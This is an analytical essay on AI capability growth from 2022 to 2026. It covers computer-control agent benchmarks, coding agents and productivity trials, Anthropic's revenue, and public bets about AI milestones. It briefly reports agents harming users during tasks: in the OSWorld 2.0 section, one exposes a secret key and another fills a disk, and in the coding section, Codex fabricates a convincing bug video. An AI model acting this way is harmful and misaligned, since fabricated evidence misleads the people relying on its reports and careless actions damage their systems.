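Lake and Baroni expected systematic networks to need far less training data and to improve machine translation and language modelling. Instead, translation and language modelling improved first, with more data, and the models that later mastered SCAN by prompting had been trained on a large part of the public web. People were already paying for ChatGPT months before the 2023 study appeared.

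In July 2023, program-aided arithmetic became available to all paying users of ChatGPT through the code interpreter. They could upload a spreadsheet and ask for averages and charts. The answers were far more reliable than a model's own arithmetic, but people who knew the formulas had long been able to do the same work in a spreadsheet. OpenAI's weekly user totals begin only in November 2023, so it is impossible to tell from them whether the feature attracted many people.

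The Olympiad results had no visible effect on sales. OpenAI's gold-medal model was not on sale when it won, and ChatGPT's growth slowed that autumn. Research mathematicians have gained a good deal, as OpenAI's claimed proof of the cycle double cover conjecture suggests, but there are few of them. The larger commercial value lay in writing and running programs, which program-aided models had done only as a means to an end.

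## Computer control and the remote worker, 2022 to 2026

A lot of office work takes more than writing programs, because many companies have systems that staff can reach only through forms, menus and buttons. With function calling, a model can use a service only after a developer has built a connection to it. A model that could look at a screen and work a mouse and keyboard could in principle use any software a person can.

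### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, included computer control in a forecast in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his essay series Situational Awareness. He thought GPT-4 already had the "raw smarts" for a good part of many people's jobs but was "hobbled" by simple limits. He called removing such a limit "unhobbling" and gave chain of thought as one example. Another came from METR's tests of agents, where GPT-4's base model scored 5%, the tuned version OpenAI released scored 20%, and better tuning, tools and scaffolding later brought the same base model to nearly 40%.

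He named three ingredients that were still missing:

- *Onboarding.* GPT-4 was like a clever employee five minutes into the job, who hasn't read the company's documents or met anyone. He thought a model that could read very long inputs might solve this.
- *Long work.* GPT-4 could think coherently for hundreds of tokens, which he equated to a few minutes of a person's thinking. Millions of tokens would be equivalent to months.
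- *Using a computer.* He considered this perhaps the most straightforward. Models that understand images would join video calls, send messages and use a company's software as people do.

A system with all three would be a drop-in remote worker. A company could take it on like a new employee, give it a large project and let it work alone for weeks. Aschenbrenner expected something like this by the end of 2027, possibly from a base model not much better than GPT-4. He also said that the error bars were large and that progress might stop at "merely expert chatbots".

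Aschenbrenner's argument for a jump in economic value depends on how long integration takes. Suppose a company needs 18 months to rebuild its invoicing around a new model, and a much better model comes out every 12 months. The company never gets the full benefit of any of them. Then a model arrives that can do the invoicing with the company's existing software, and the company gains several generations of progress at once. Aschenbrenner called this a "sonic boom" effect. He wrote that if integration takes longer than unhobbling, the jump in economic value "could be somewhat discontinuous".

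This is a cautious version of the payoff-threshold argument, with the threshold at the point where companies no longer have to redesign their work. The jump also requires all three ingredients, so he did not predict that computer control alone would cause it.

### From screenshot to click

A model operates a screen through a loop, much like a chain of tool calls:

1. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's request, such as to submit a travel claim.
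2. The model writes an action, for example a click at a point 640 pixels from the left and 412 from the top.
3. The harness carries out the click and waits for the page to respond.
4. It takes another screenshot, and the model chooses its next action.
5. The loop continues until the model declares the task finished or reaches a limit on steps.

The model can misread a label, click just beside a button, or act on a page that has changed since the screenshot. These errors compound over many steps. The table assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. Its last column uses 318 steps, the average that Claude Opus 4.7 took on the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer jobs.

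| Success per step | Finishes 50 steps | Finishes 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7.7% | Practically never |
| 99% | 60.5% | 4.1% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 72.7% |

Over 50 steps, a gain of four percentage points in the success rate of each step can turn a system that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds. Real agents can repair their mistakes, but *OSWorld 2.0* found that every model it examined spent less than 7% of its activity on recovery and repair.

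### WebArena and OSWorld

In February 2022, DeepMind researchers reported that an agent using a mouse and keyboard matched average human performance on MiniWoB++, a set of very small web tasks. That autumn, the start-up Adept showed a model carrying out requests in a web browser.

Realistic websites were much harder. In July 2023 Shuyan Zhou and colleagues introduced WebArena, with 812 tasks on working copies of sites such as an online shop and a discussion forum. People completed 78% of the tasks, while the best GPT-4 agent completed 14%. OSWorld, which Tianbao Xie and colleagues released in April 2024, extended the idea to whole computers. Its 369 tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting, involve desktop software, files and websites, and a program checks the computer's final state.

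Anthropic offered computer control to developers in October 2024 with a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which worked in its own web browser and handed control back to the user for passwords and payments. Operator scored 58% on WebArena, 20 points below people. In July OpenAI combined Operator with deep research as ChatGPT agent.

The table shows general-purpose models' scores on OSWorld. The two Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores appear in LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only* and *OSWorld Extended*. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, LLM Stats' *OSWorld* lists Opus 4.6, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Fable 5.

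| Date | System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| – | People | 72.4% |
| April 2024 | Best GPT-4 agent | 12.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9%, or 22.0% with more steps |
| January 2025 | Operator | 38.1% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

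Operator made the most abrupt advance. The best score rose by about 1.5 points a month between April and October 2024, and Operator then added 16 points in three months. By AI Impacts' method, Operator was about seven months ahead of the trend, though that trend is based on only two earlier scores. From Operator to Opus 4.6, the record rose by slightly under 3 points a month. Computer control reached the human score about 16 months after its first commercial version.

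The human score is a modest standard. The people tested were computer science students who hadn't used the programs before, and the typical task takes about two minutes. Comparing model scores with it is also inexact, because the scores from Opus 4.5 onwards come from OSWorld-Verified, a revised edition. According to gentic.news, the July 2025 revision fixed over 300 faults.

### Finishing a whole job

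For OSWorld 2.0, Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong's XLANG Lab wrote 108 longer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as in the original test. In one task, the agent has to submit a travel claim through an old-fashioned company website. It must follow a written guide, match receipts in an email account against bank charges, and find an employee's details in a previous claim. Halfway through, a new email changes what the agent should do. The agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user, whose replies come from another model.

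Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. *Full completion* requires all of them, while the *partial score* gives credit for each one met.

| Model, June 2026 | Full completion | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | About $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | About $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | About $26 |

These models scored about 80% on the original OSWorld. Opus 4.8's partial score includes full marks for the tasks it finished, so it must have averaged about 43% on the others. A claim form that is 43% right may be worthless to an employer, or a net loss if someone has to find the errors. At $72 an attempt, each finished task cost about $350, excluding the cost of checking which tasks were finished.

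GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, but no model in that comparison completed any task longer than about two and three-quarter hours.

Agents had less trouble with clicking than with remembering instructions, noticing new messages, asking instead of guessing, and checking their work. They could also do harm while making progress. One published a software project, exposing a secret key in its files. Another downloaded so much audio that it filled the computer's disk.

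The agents can often avoid the screen by programming, though Aschenbrenner had expected models to use computers "like a human would". GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its activity to writing code, calling services directly or editing files, and Opus 4.7 split its effort about equally between these methods and the graphical interface. This makes it hard to isolate how much screen control contributed.

Scores have since risen quickly, but they are harder to compare. Snorkel AI, a research partner in the project, lists Claude Opus 5 twice on its page *OSWorld 2.0*. Both entries use the same effort setting, but one has 44.3% full completion and 77.7% partial, and the other has 31.4% and 68.3%. Steel.dev, which collects such results, warns that an August edition changed the tasks and the grading. It also says that OpenAI's figures, 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, are partial scores on a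 subset of tasks that runs offline. Epoch AI charts only full completion, which better indicates whether someone could hand over a job.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Computer control matters economically if it lets AI do work that people pay for. OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a nursing plan. Experts in each occupation compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1 did best at launch. Experts rated its work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

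*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name a month after GDPval and gave a very different picture. The benchmark uses projects that freelancers had already completed for clients, including architectural plans, animated advertisements, 3D models and data analysis. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from the freelance platform Upwork, with a median price of $200 and a median working time of 11.5 hours. Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the AI's work passes.

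The best agent at launch had a rate of 2.5%. ChatGPT agent, the successor to Operator, reached 1.25%. GPT-5.2 also reached only 2.5%, although its work had equalled or beaten professionals' in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons. The likely reason is that GDPval tasks come with background material and mostly involve producing documents, slides or spreadsheets, whereas many freelance projects require specialised visual software and sets of files that fit together. Scale Labs found amateurish work in 46% of failed projects and incomplete work in 36%. In some, a house changed shape between pictures.

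| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| 10 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*; Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1%. The test setup had changed as well as the model. At launch, agents had a budget of $30 per project and worked either from a command line or through a graphical screen. By July, they could combine the two and had over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours, and a budget of $50 or $150. A second agent criticised each piece of work until it approved the work or the money ran out.

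*Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article from Welingelichte Kringen, reports the November score, which may be the closest thing to a jump in tests of paid work. Fable 5.1 scored 17.9% and the next version scored 41.3%, a gap far too large to be chance with 240 projects. Whether this counts as a discontinuity depends on the trend fitted to the earlier scores. The best score rose by about 1.5 points a month between October and July, and on that linear trend November's score came about a year early. But the best score had also been doubling about every three and a half months, and on that exponential trend November's score came less than a month early. The exponential fits the earlier scores better, although it can't continue for long because scores can't exceed 100%.

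Human judges are still necessary. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to agree with people about older AI models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but someone had to open its 3D model to notice that it was crude and misshapen.

### Crashing waves or rising tides

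In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether automation comes suddenly. In a *crashing wave*, a small improvement takes AI from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding, so the workers who do those tasks have little warning. In a *rising tide*, success rates climb gradually across many tasks at once.

They took 6,648 tasks from the US government's database of occupations and had 41 language models attempt realistic examples. Workers with experience of each task gave more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that a manager could use the answer without edits. To see how success depends on the time T that a person needs, they fitted

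log(success / failure) = α + β log₁₀ T

A strongly negative β means success falls steeply as tasks get longer, which is the condition for a crashing wave. Mertens and colleagues found a β of −0.27, against −1.08 in METR's data on software and research tasks. With METR's slope, a model that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks would succeed at 75% of six-minute tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks. With the flatter slope, it would succeed at 57% and 43%.

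The best models' success rate on tasks that take about 1.5 hours rose from 60% in spring 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect models to complete most such tasks acceptably 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. They regard this as an upper bound because growth in computing may slow.

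The study is good evidence of broad, gradual improvement in text work, but it didn't test computer control. Each prompt contained all the necessary information, answers were limited to 700 words, and models didn't have to open files or operate software. The study also used GPT-4 to select tasks where a language model would save time.

Tests that involve software give conflicting results on the effect of task length. On OSWorld 2.0, the rate of full completion falls sharply on long tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, success doesn't fall as projects get longer. A model can fail at a short job such as transcribing music, yet finish in minutes digital art that would take a person hours. Perhaps length matters most when one early mistake ruins everything after it.

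### Did the remote worker arrive?

| Kind of date | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | DeepMind's agent completed small web exercises by mouse and keyboard | February 2022 |
| Passing a test stated beforehand | Claude Opus 4.6 edged past the human score that OSWorld had published in 2024 | February 2026 |
| General release | Anthropic offered computer control to developers; ChatGPT agent reached ordinary subscribers | October 2024; July 2025 |
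| Dependable use | Short, routine tasks only, as a rough judgment; not yet for jobs lasting hours | 2026 |

OpenAI now advertises GPT-6 Astra for filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising calendars. These are real uses, but they are routine tasks that make up only part of a job.

None of the dates coincides with a jump in usefulness. Operator was at first available only to Americans who paid $200 a month, so it can't explain ChatGPT's rapid growth in early 2025. ChatGPT's growth slowed after ChatGPT agent appeared that July, and was even slower in the six months after Opus 4.6 passed the human score. User totals are a crude measure because they don't show how many people had a model operate a screen. Coding agents earned much more than agents that operate a screen, but they work largely through text and commands.

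If companies could buy AI remote workers of the kind Aschenbrenner described, freelance work should show the effect. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. That looks more like a changing market than a sudden replacement of people, though both companies have an interest in presenting it that way.

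Aschenbrenner's defenders can say that his prediction has not yet been tested, because computer control was only one of three ingredients. Models still don't learn a job as a new employee does, and they can't work unsupervised for weeks. Mertens and colleagues found that even in text work, the best models could reach 80% success only on tasks of about five minutes or less. An employer who has to check everything saves little, so usefulness could still rise sharply once reliability is high enough. Aschenbrenner's deadline is also more than a year away.

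This is a reasonable defence of the forecast, but it gives up the stronger claim that the lack of computer control alone was holding back everything else. Partial versions have also been visibly improving, with freelance automation rising from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months, so companies have had reason to start adapting. The "sonic boom" would require companies to get little from these systems and then a great deal from a later one, without changing their software or procedures in between.

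## Coding agents and paid use, 2025 to 2026

Some programmers say coding agents suddenly became very useful to them in December 2025, after being of little use for most of the year. Anthropic, which sells one of the leading agents, had 14 times as much revenue in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025.

### One session with a coding agent

Programmers keep a project's files in a *repository*. They save each set of related changes as a *commit* and submit finished work as a *pull request*, which colleagues review before it joins the main version. A *release* is a numbered version for others to use.

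Suppose an online shop charges tax twice on gift cards. A session of the kind that Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, describe would go roughly like this:

1. The programmer describes the fault and asks the agent to fix it.
2. The agent searches the repository for the code that calculates tax and reads the files that use it.
3. It edits three files and adds a test that buys a gift card and checks the total.
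4. It runs all the tests. One fails, because refunds still use the old calculation.
5. It reads the error message, corrects the refund code and runs the tests again.
6. The programmer reviews the changes and accepts them or asks for more.

Some agents work while the programmer watches. Others work alone on a remote computer and come back with a pull request.

The session combines several earlier ingredients. Instruction tuning gets the model to attempt the fix, tool calls let it search files and run tests, and reasoning helps it work out why a test failed. The model rarely needs to operate a screen, because code, commands and error messages are all text. The tests also show many of its mistakes, so it can fix them before they ruin the rest of the job.

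### The agents before December 2025

| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| June 2022 | GitHub Copilot, which completes code as the programmer types |
| February 2025 | Claude Code and Copilot's agent mode |
| May 2025 | OpenAI's Codex and a GitHub agent, both able to work alone; Claude Opus 4 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with Claude Code 2.0 |
| November and December 2025 | GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 |
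| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 |

Products with all the main ingredients were therefore on sale about nine months before the change that programmers reported. The models of late 2025 did the same things better, with no obvious new component.

### What Karpathy wrote, and when

The best-known report comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla. In October 2025 he said agents "just don't work", according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. The headline's word "useless" overstates his view, since he also said that month that he sometimes used an agent for certain types of code.

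On 26 December Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and that he thought he could be ten times more powerful if he properly combined what had become available over roughly the past year. In January he reported that he had gone from writing 80% of his code by hand in November to leaving 80% to agents in December. *Karpathy on Claude Code*, a summary of those notes, quotes him saying that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence".

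His strongest statement, which Willison (2026) quoted on 26 February, was that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He added "a number of asterisks", but said the change had come specifically in December and not gradually. His explanation differed slightly between December, when he put part of the change down to learning to use existing tools, and February, when he credited better models.

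The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* reports that an agent built Karpathy a video-analysis dashboard in 30 minutes, a job he thought would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. He also warned that agents make subtle conceptual mistakes, like "sloppy junior developers".

Other programmers date the change differently. *An AI Odyssey, Part 4* describes two big improvements, one in summer 2025 and one in December and January. It roughly estimates that agents helped with 20% of the writer's coding effort in August and about 60% by early 2026. Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, says he was already using agents heavily by mid to late 2025. His use had begun to grow after an experience he called great, even though Codex had produced a convincing but fabricated video of a bug,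 filmed in a fake browser.

### METR's two trials

Programmers can misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. They took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more reliable lesson than "AI slows down developers".

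The follow-up began in August 2025 with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports the change in time with AI:

| Developers | Change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that would take him 20 hours but that an agent could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

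METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the new data suggest "material acceleration", a stronger claim than the intervals alone justify. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* puts the average speedup at about 6%, or 20% with assumptions that deliberately favour AI. Neither trial compares the weeks before December with the weeks after. Together they make it likely that agents went from slowing work down to modestly speeding it up during 2025, at least for experienced people working on code they knew well.

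### One company's attempt to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double their merged pull requests within a year using AI. Average pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, reaching the target in the tenth month.

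To separate the effect of starting to use AI from the effect of continued use, He and colleagues fitted

log(pull requests) = developer's own baseline + 0.143 × (uses AI) + 0.041 × log(1 + AI-written lines so far) − 0.05 × (after the announcement)

At April 2026 levels of use, the last three terms are 0.14, 0.45 and −0.05. They sum to 0.54, which corresponds to a 72% increase (e^0.54 ≈ 1.72), and in the model, accumulated use accounts for most of it. A stricter version, which compares each developer only with colleagues in the same month, gives 46%. He and colleagues are cautious about the term for accumulated use because productive people also use AI more.

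The gain was 1.51-fold three months after a developer started, 1.55-fold after six and 1.99-fold after nine. Many started in the summer of 2025, so their ninth month fell in spring 2026. The late rise could come from practice or from Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He and colleagues tried to measure the effect of each new model, but they found just as large an effect for a made-up release date in August 2025 as for the real ones.

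The extra work strained code review. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and more of the remaining reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, although that is a crude measure of quality. The company put no limit on spending for its AI tools, so its gains are probably better than average.

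### Code written and software released

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the increase about five to seven months after adoption.

| Output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the programmer |
|---|---|---|
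| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a formula for each stage of the work. If the output of one stage rises by a factor A while people put the same effort into the next, the next stage's output rises by

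G = (θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how much a stage depends on the output of the one before, and σ measures how easily that output can replace people's effort. The best fit to the autocomplete results is θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which gives ρ = −3. With these values, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 43%, ten times as much code raises it by 59%, and unlimited code adds almost nothing more. After all five later stages, even unlimited code raises releases by only about 9%. Agents raise releases by more than that because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests.

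The software data are some of the best evidence for the second premise of the missing-piece argument, that a surplus of one ability cannot make up for the lack of another. In the toy formula U = a × b × c, multiplying one ability by ten still multiplies the result by ten. The data suggest a much stricter limit, although Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised. If agents became good at reviewing, testing and planning releases, some of the gain now limited to earlier stages could quickly reach finished software.

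Little of it has reached users so far. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. People may need time to find the good ones, or most of the additional apps may not be worth using.

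Estimates of how much code AI writes depend heavily on what researchers count. METR's February 2026 figure is that Claude Code signed about 4% of commits on GitHub. Demirer and colleagues put its share of public commits at over 5% in early 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds traceable use of AI in 17% of pull requests across 224 organisations. About 90% of pull requests carried a label crediting AI at the company He and colleagues studied. The first three figures miss AI-written code that programmers submit under their own names, and none of them measures whether the code was worth writing.

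### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and the filing is a more reliable record than press reports. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* gives $11.56 billion for the second quarter alone and notes that Anthropic left its run-rate (annualised) revenue blank, so run-rate figures in the press do not come from the filing.

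Subtraction gives the other periods. The last column converts the growth between the midpoints of neighbouring periods into a yearly rate.

| Period | Average revenue per quarter | Yearly growth since the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $0.58 billion | – |
| Second half of 2025 | $1.71 billion | About 9-fold |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | About 15-fold |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | About 36-fold |

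Revenue growth clearly sped up after December, but by AI Impacts' method the jump is small because revenue was already growing so fast. At its 2025 growth rate, revenue would have been between $6.6 billion and $8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, depending on how one measures that rate. It reached its actual second-quarter level two to three months earlier than it would have at that rate.

These sales reflect real demand rather than prices set far below cost. Anthropic's operating loss was only $0.7 billion. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, gives a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge caused by the company's rising value. Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much.

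Coding's share of the growth is harder to determine. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* credits an early focus on coding for the company's rise and says most revenue comes from businesses that pay by the amount of text processed. But the totals include all other uses of Claude, and some customers may have switched from competitors.

Spending can also grow much faster than output. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

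### A threshold, a combination or late notice?

A *payoff threshold in reliability* fits Karpathy's account best. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an essay from August 2025, had suggested that people could shift quickly from using AI as a tool to mostly watching it work, like a phase change. A toy calculation shows how this could happen without a sudden improvement in the agents. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand, and handing it to an agent takes 30 minutes of explaining and checking. If the agent fails, the programmer still has to spend the hour doing the job by hand.

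- At a 45% success rate, using the agent takes 63 minutes on average, so a sensible programmer never does.
- At 55% it takes 57 minutes, so the programmer always does.
- At 90% it takes 36 minutes.

Use jumps from nothing to everything near 50%, but the time saved is only three minutes at that point and grows steadily from there. This would explain how Karpathy could reverse his habits in a few weeks while trials found modest speedups. Revenue could also jump without a matching jump in usefulness, because customers pay for each use.

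Demirer and colleagues provide the best measurement supporting a threshold. Among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the gain in commits fell and then levelled off under Opus 4 and 4.1, but rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. Early users of autocomplete, which kept the same model, had no such rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models mattered more than practice, whereas He and colleagues' results allow practice a larger role. The sharp rise after months without one supports Demirer and colleagues' conclusion, but the chart covers only a few weeks of Opus 4.5, and the comparison with autocomplete is limited because its users have much less to learn.

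The idea that several ingredients complete one another explains why agents work at all, because a model needs tools to run a test and good reasoning to use the result. But the combination was on sale from February 2025, so it does not explain a change in December unless the parts had to reach a certain quality together, in which case this is a version of the threshold explanation.

Ordinary exponential growth, noticed late, explains most of the revenue. Sales had been growing about tenfold a year since 2023, and at that rate they would have seemed negligible until shortly before they became enormous. Luu's heavy use in 2025 also suggests that agents were already good enough for some people. This explanation doesn't account for the faster growth of 2026.

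Most likely, agents improved steadily and in late 2025 became reliable enough for many programmers to hand over whole tasks. That brought spending forward by a few months. No single ingredient explains the growth.

Better experiments could separate these explanations. Researchers could test an early 2025 model and an early 2026 model on the same jobs, each with the software from both years. If the ingredients complement one another, upgrading both model and software should help far more than the combined gains from upgrading each alone. If there is a threshold, success rates should rise smoothly from model to model, but programmers should start handing over each type of job once success reaches about the same rate. If people merely noticed late, programmers who had never tried an agent should be nearly as impressed by a model from summer 2025 as by one from 2026. A company could also give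 a new model to a random half of its programmers a month before the rest, to separate the model's effect from that of growing experience, which He and colleagues could not do.

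## Bets and forecasts about missing pieces

To bet on a missing ingredient, two people have to agree beforehand on what would count as its arrival. Few critics specified this in their lists. Only a handful of such bets and dated forecasts exist, but they give some idea of whether people who name a missing ingredient can also predict when it will arrive.

### A raven with a key in its mouth

In June 2022, the best image generators could draw every object in a request but still combine them incorrectly. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, they put the lipstick on the astronaut. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expected a few months of research to fix such errors. A commenter called Vitor replied that these systems lacked an internal world model, and that a true solution might be as hard as building human-level AI.

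*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of Alexander's $100 bet. On 1 June 2025, the best image generator would make ten images for each of five prompts. One prompt asked for a stained-glass library scene in which a raven on a woman's shoulder held a key in its mouth. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail.

| Date | Generator | Prompts passed | Judge |
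|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1, though Alexander claimed 3 | Staff of the data company Surge AI |
| January 2024 | OpenAI's DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 or 4 | Alexander said 3; the LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* said 4 |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT with GPT-4o | 5 | The essayist Gwern, the agreed judge |

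Vitor lost the bet, but the gap took at least two years longer to close than Alexander first expected. Forecasters were also too optimistic. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a 90% forecast of a win in 2023, but no model won that year.

The rule was lenient. A model with a 10% chance of getting a scene right on each try has a 65% chance of getting it right at least once in ten tries, and would win the bet about three times in four. GPT-4o did much better than the rule required, getting all five scenes on the first try, according to Alexander.

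Edwin Chen, who ran Surge AI, had already questioned in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* how well the bet measured understanding, since the prompts weren't very detailed. Gary Marcus conceded the specifics of the bet in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* but objected to the suggestion that AI had mastered composition. Alexander published a harder prompt, which included a fox, a basketball, a newspaper headline and the raven again, and GPT-4o got it wrong. He compares the failure to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, and expects it to go away when models can draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue.

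OpenAI built the winning generator into the model that also wrote ChatGPT's text, so Alexander's original guess that a better language model would help looks about right. The generator's release in March 2025 brought a rush of users to ChatGPT. But many of them wanted to turn family photographs into cartoons, which doesn't depend on placing objects where a prompt specifies, such as the key in the raven's mouth.

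### Marcus's offers to Musk and his bet with Brundage

In 2022 Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered him $100,000 and named five things AI would still be unable to do that year:

- follow a film
- answer questions about a novel that go beyond the literal text
- cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
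- convert any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

Musk would win if AI managed three. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa and others joined in, bringing the stake to $500,000 (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*). Musk did not reply.

Two years later Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against this, and *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* records that an investor raised the offer to $10 million. The offer was very safe because, to win, Marcus needed only one intellectual task that the best people could do and AI could not, as he explained in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*. Musk again did not reply. *2025 in AI predictions*, which grades many people's forecasts, rates his claim "mostly false".

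Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet. Marcus and Brundage list ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. The list keeps the film, novel, code and proof tasks from 2022, drops the cooking, and adds short biographies, legal briefs and learning a new video game within hours. The last three tasks are Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, and Brundage needs AI to do at least one of them even if it does the other seven tasks.

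The forecasts depended heavily on each bet's terms. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The same page showed a 96% forecast that AI would manage at least three of the five tasks from 2022 before 2030, which would have won Musk the bet he had ignored.

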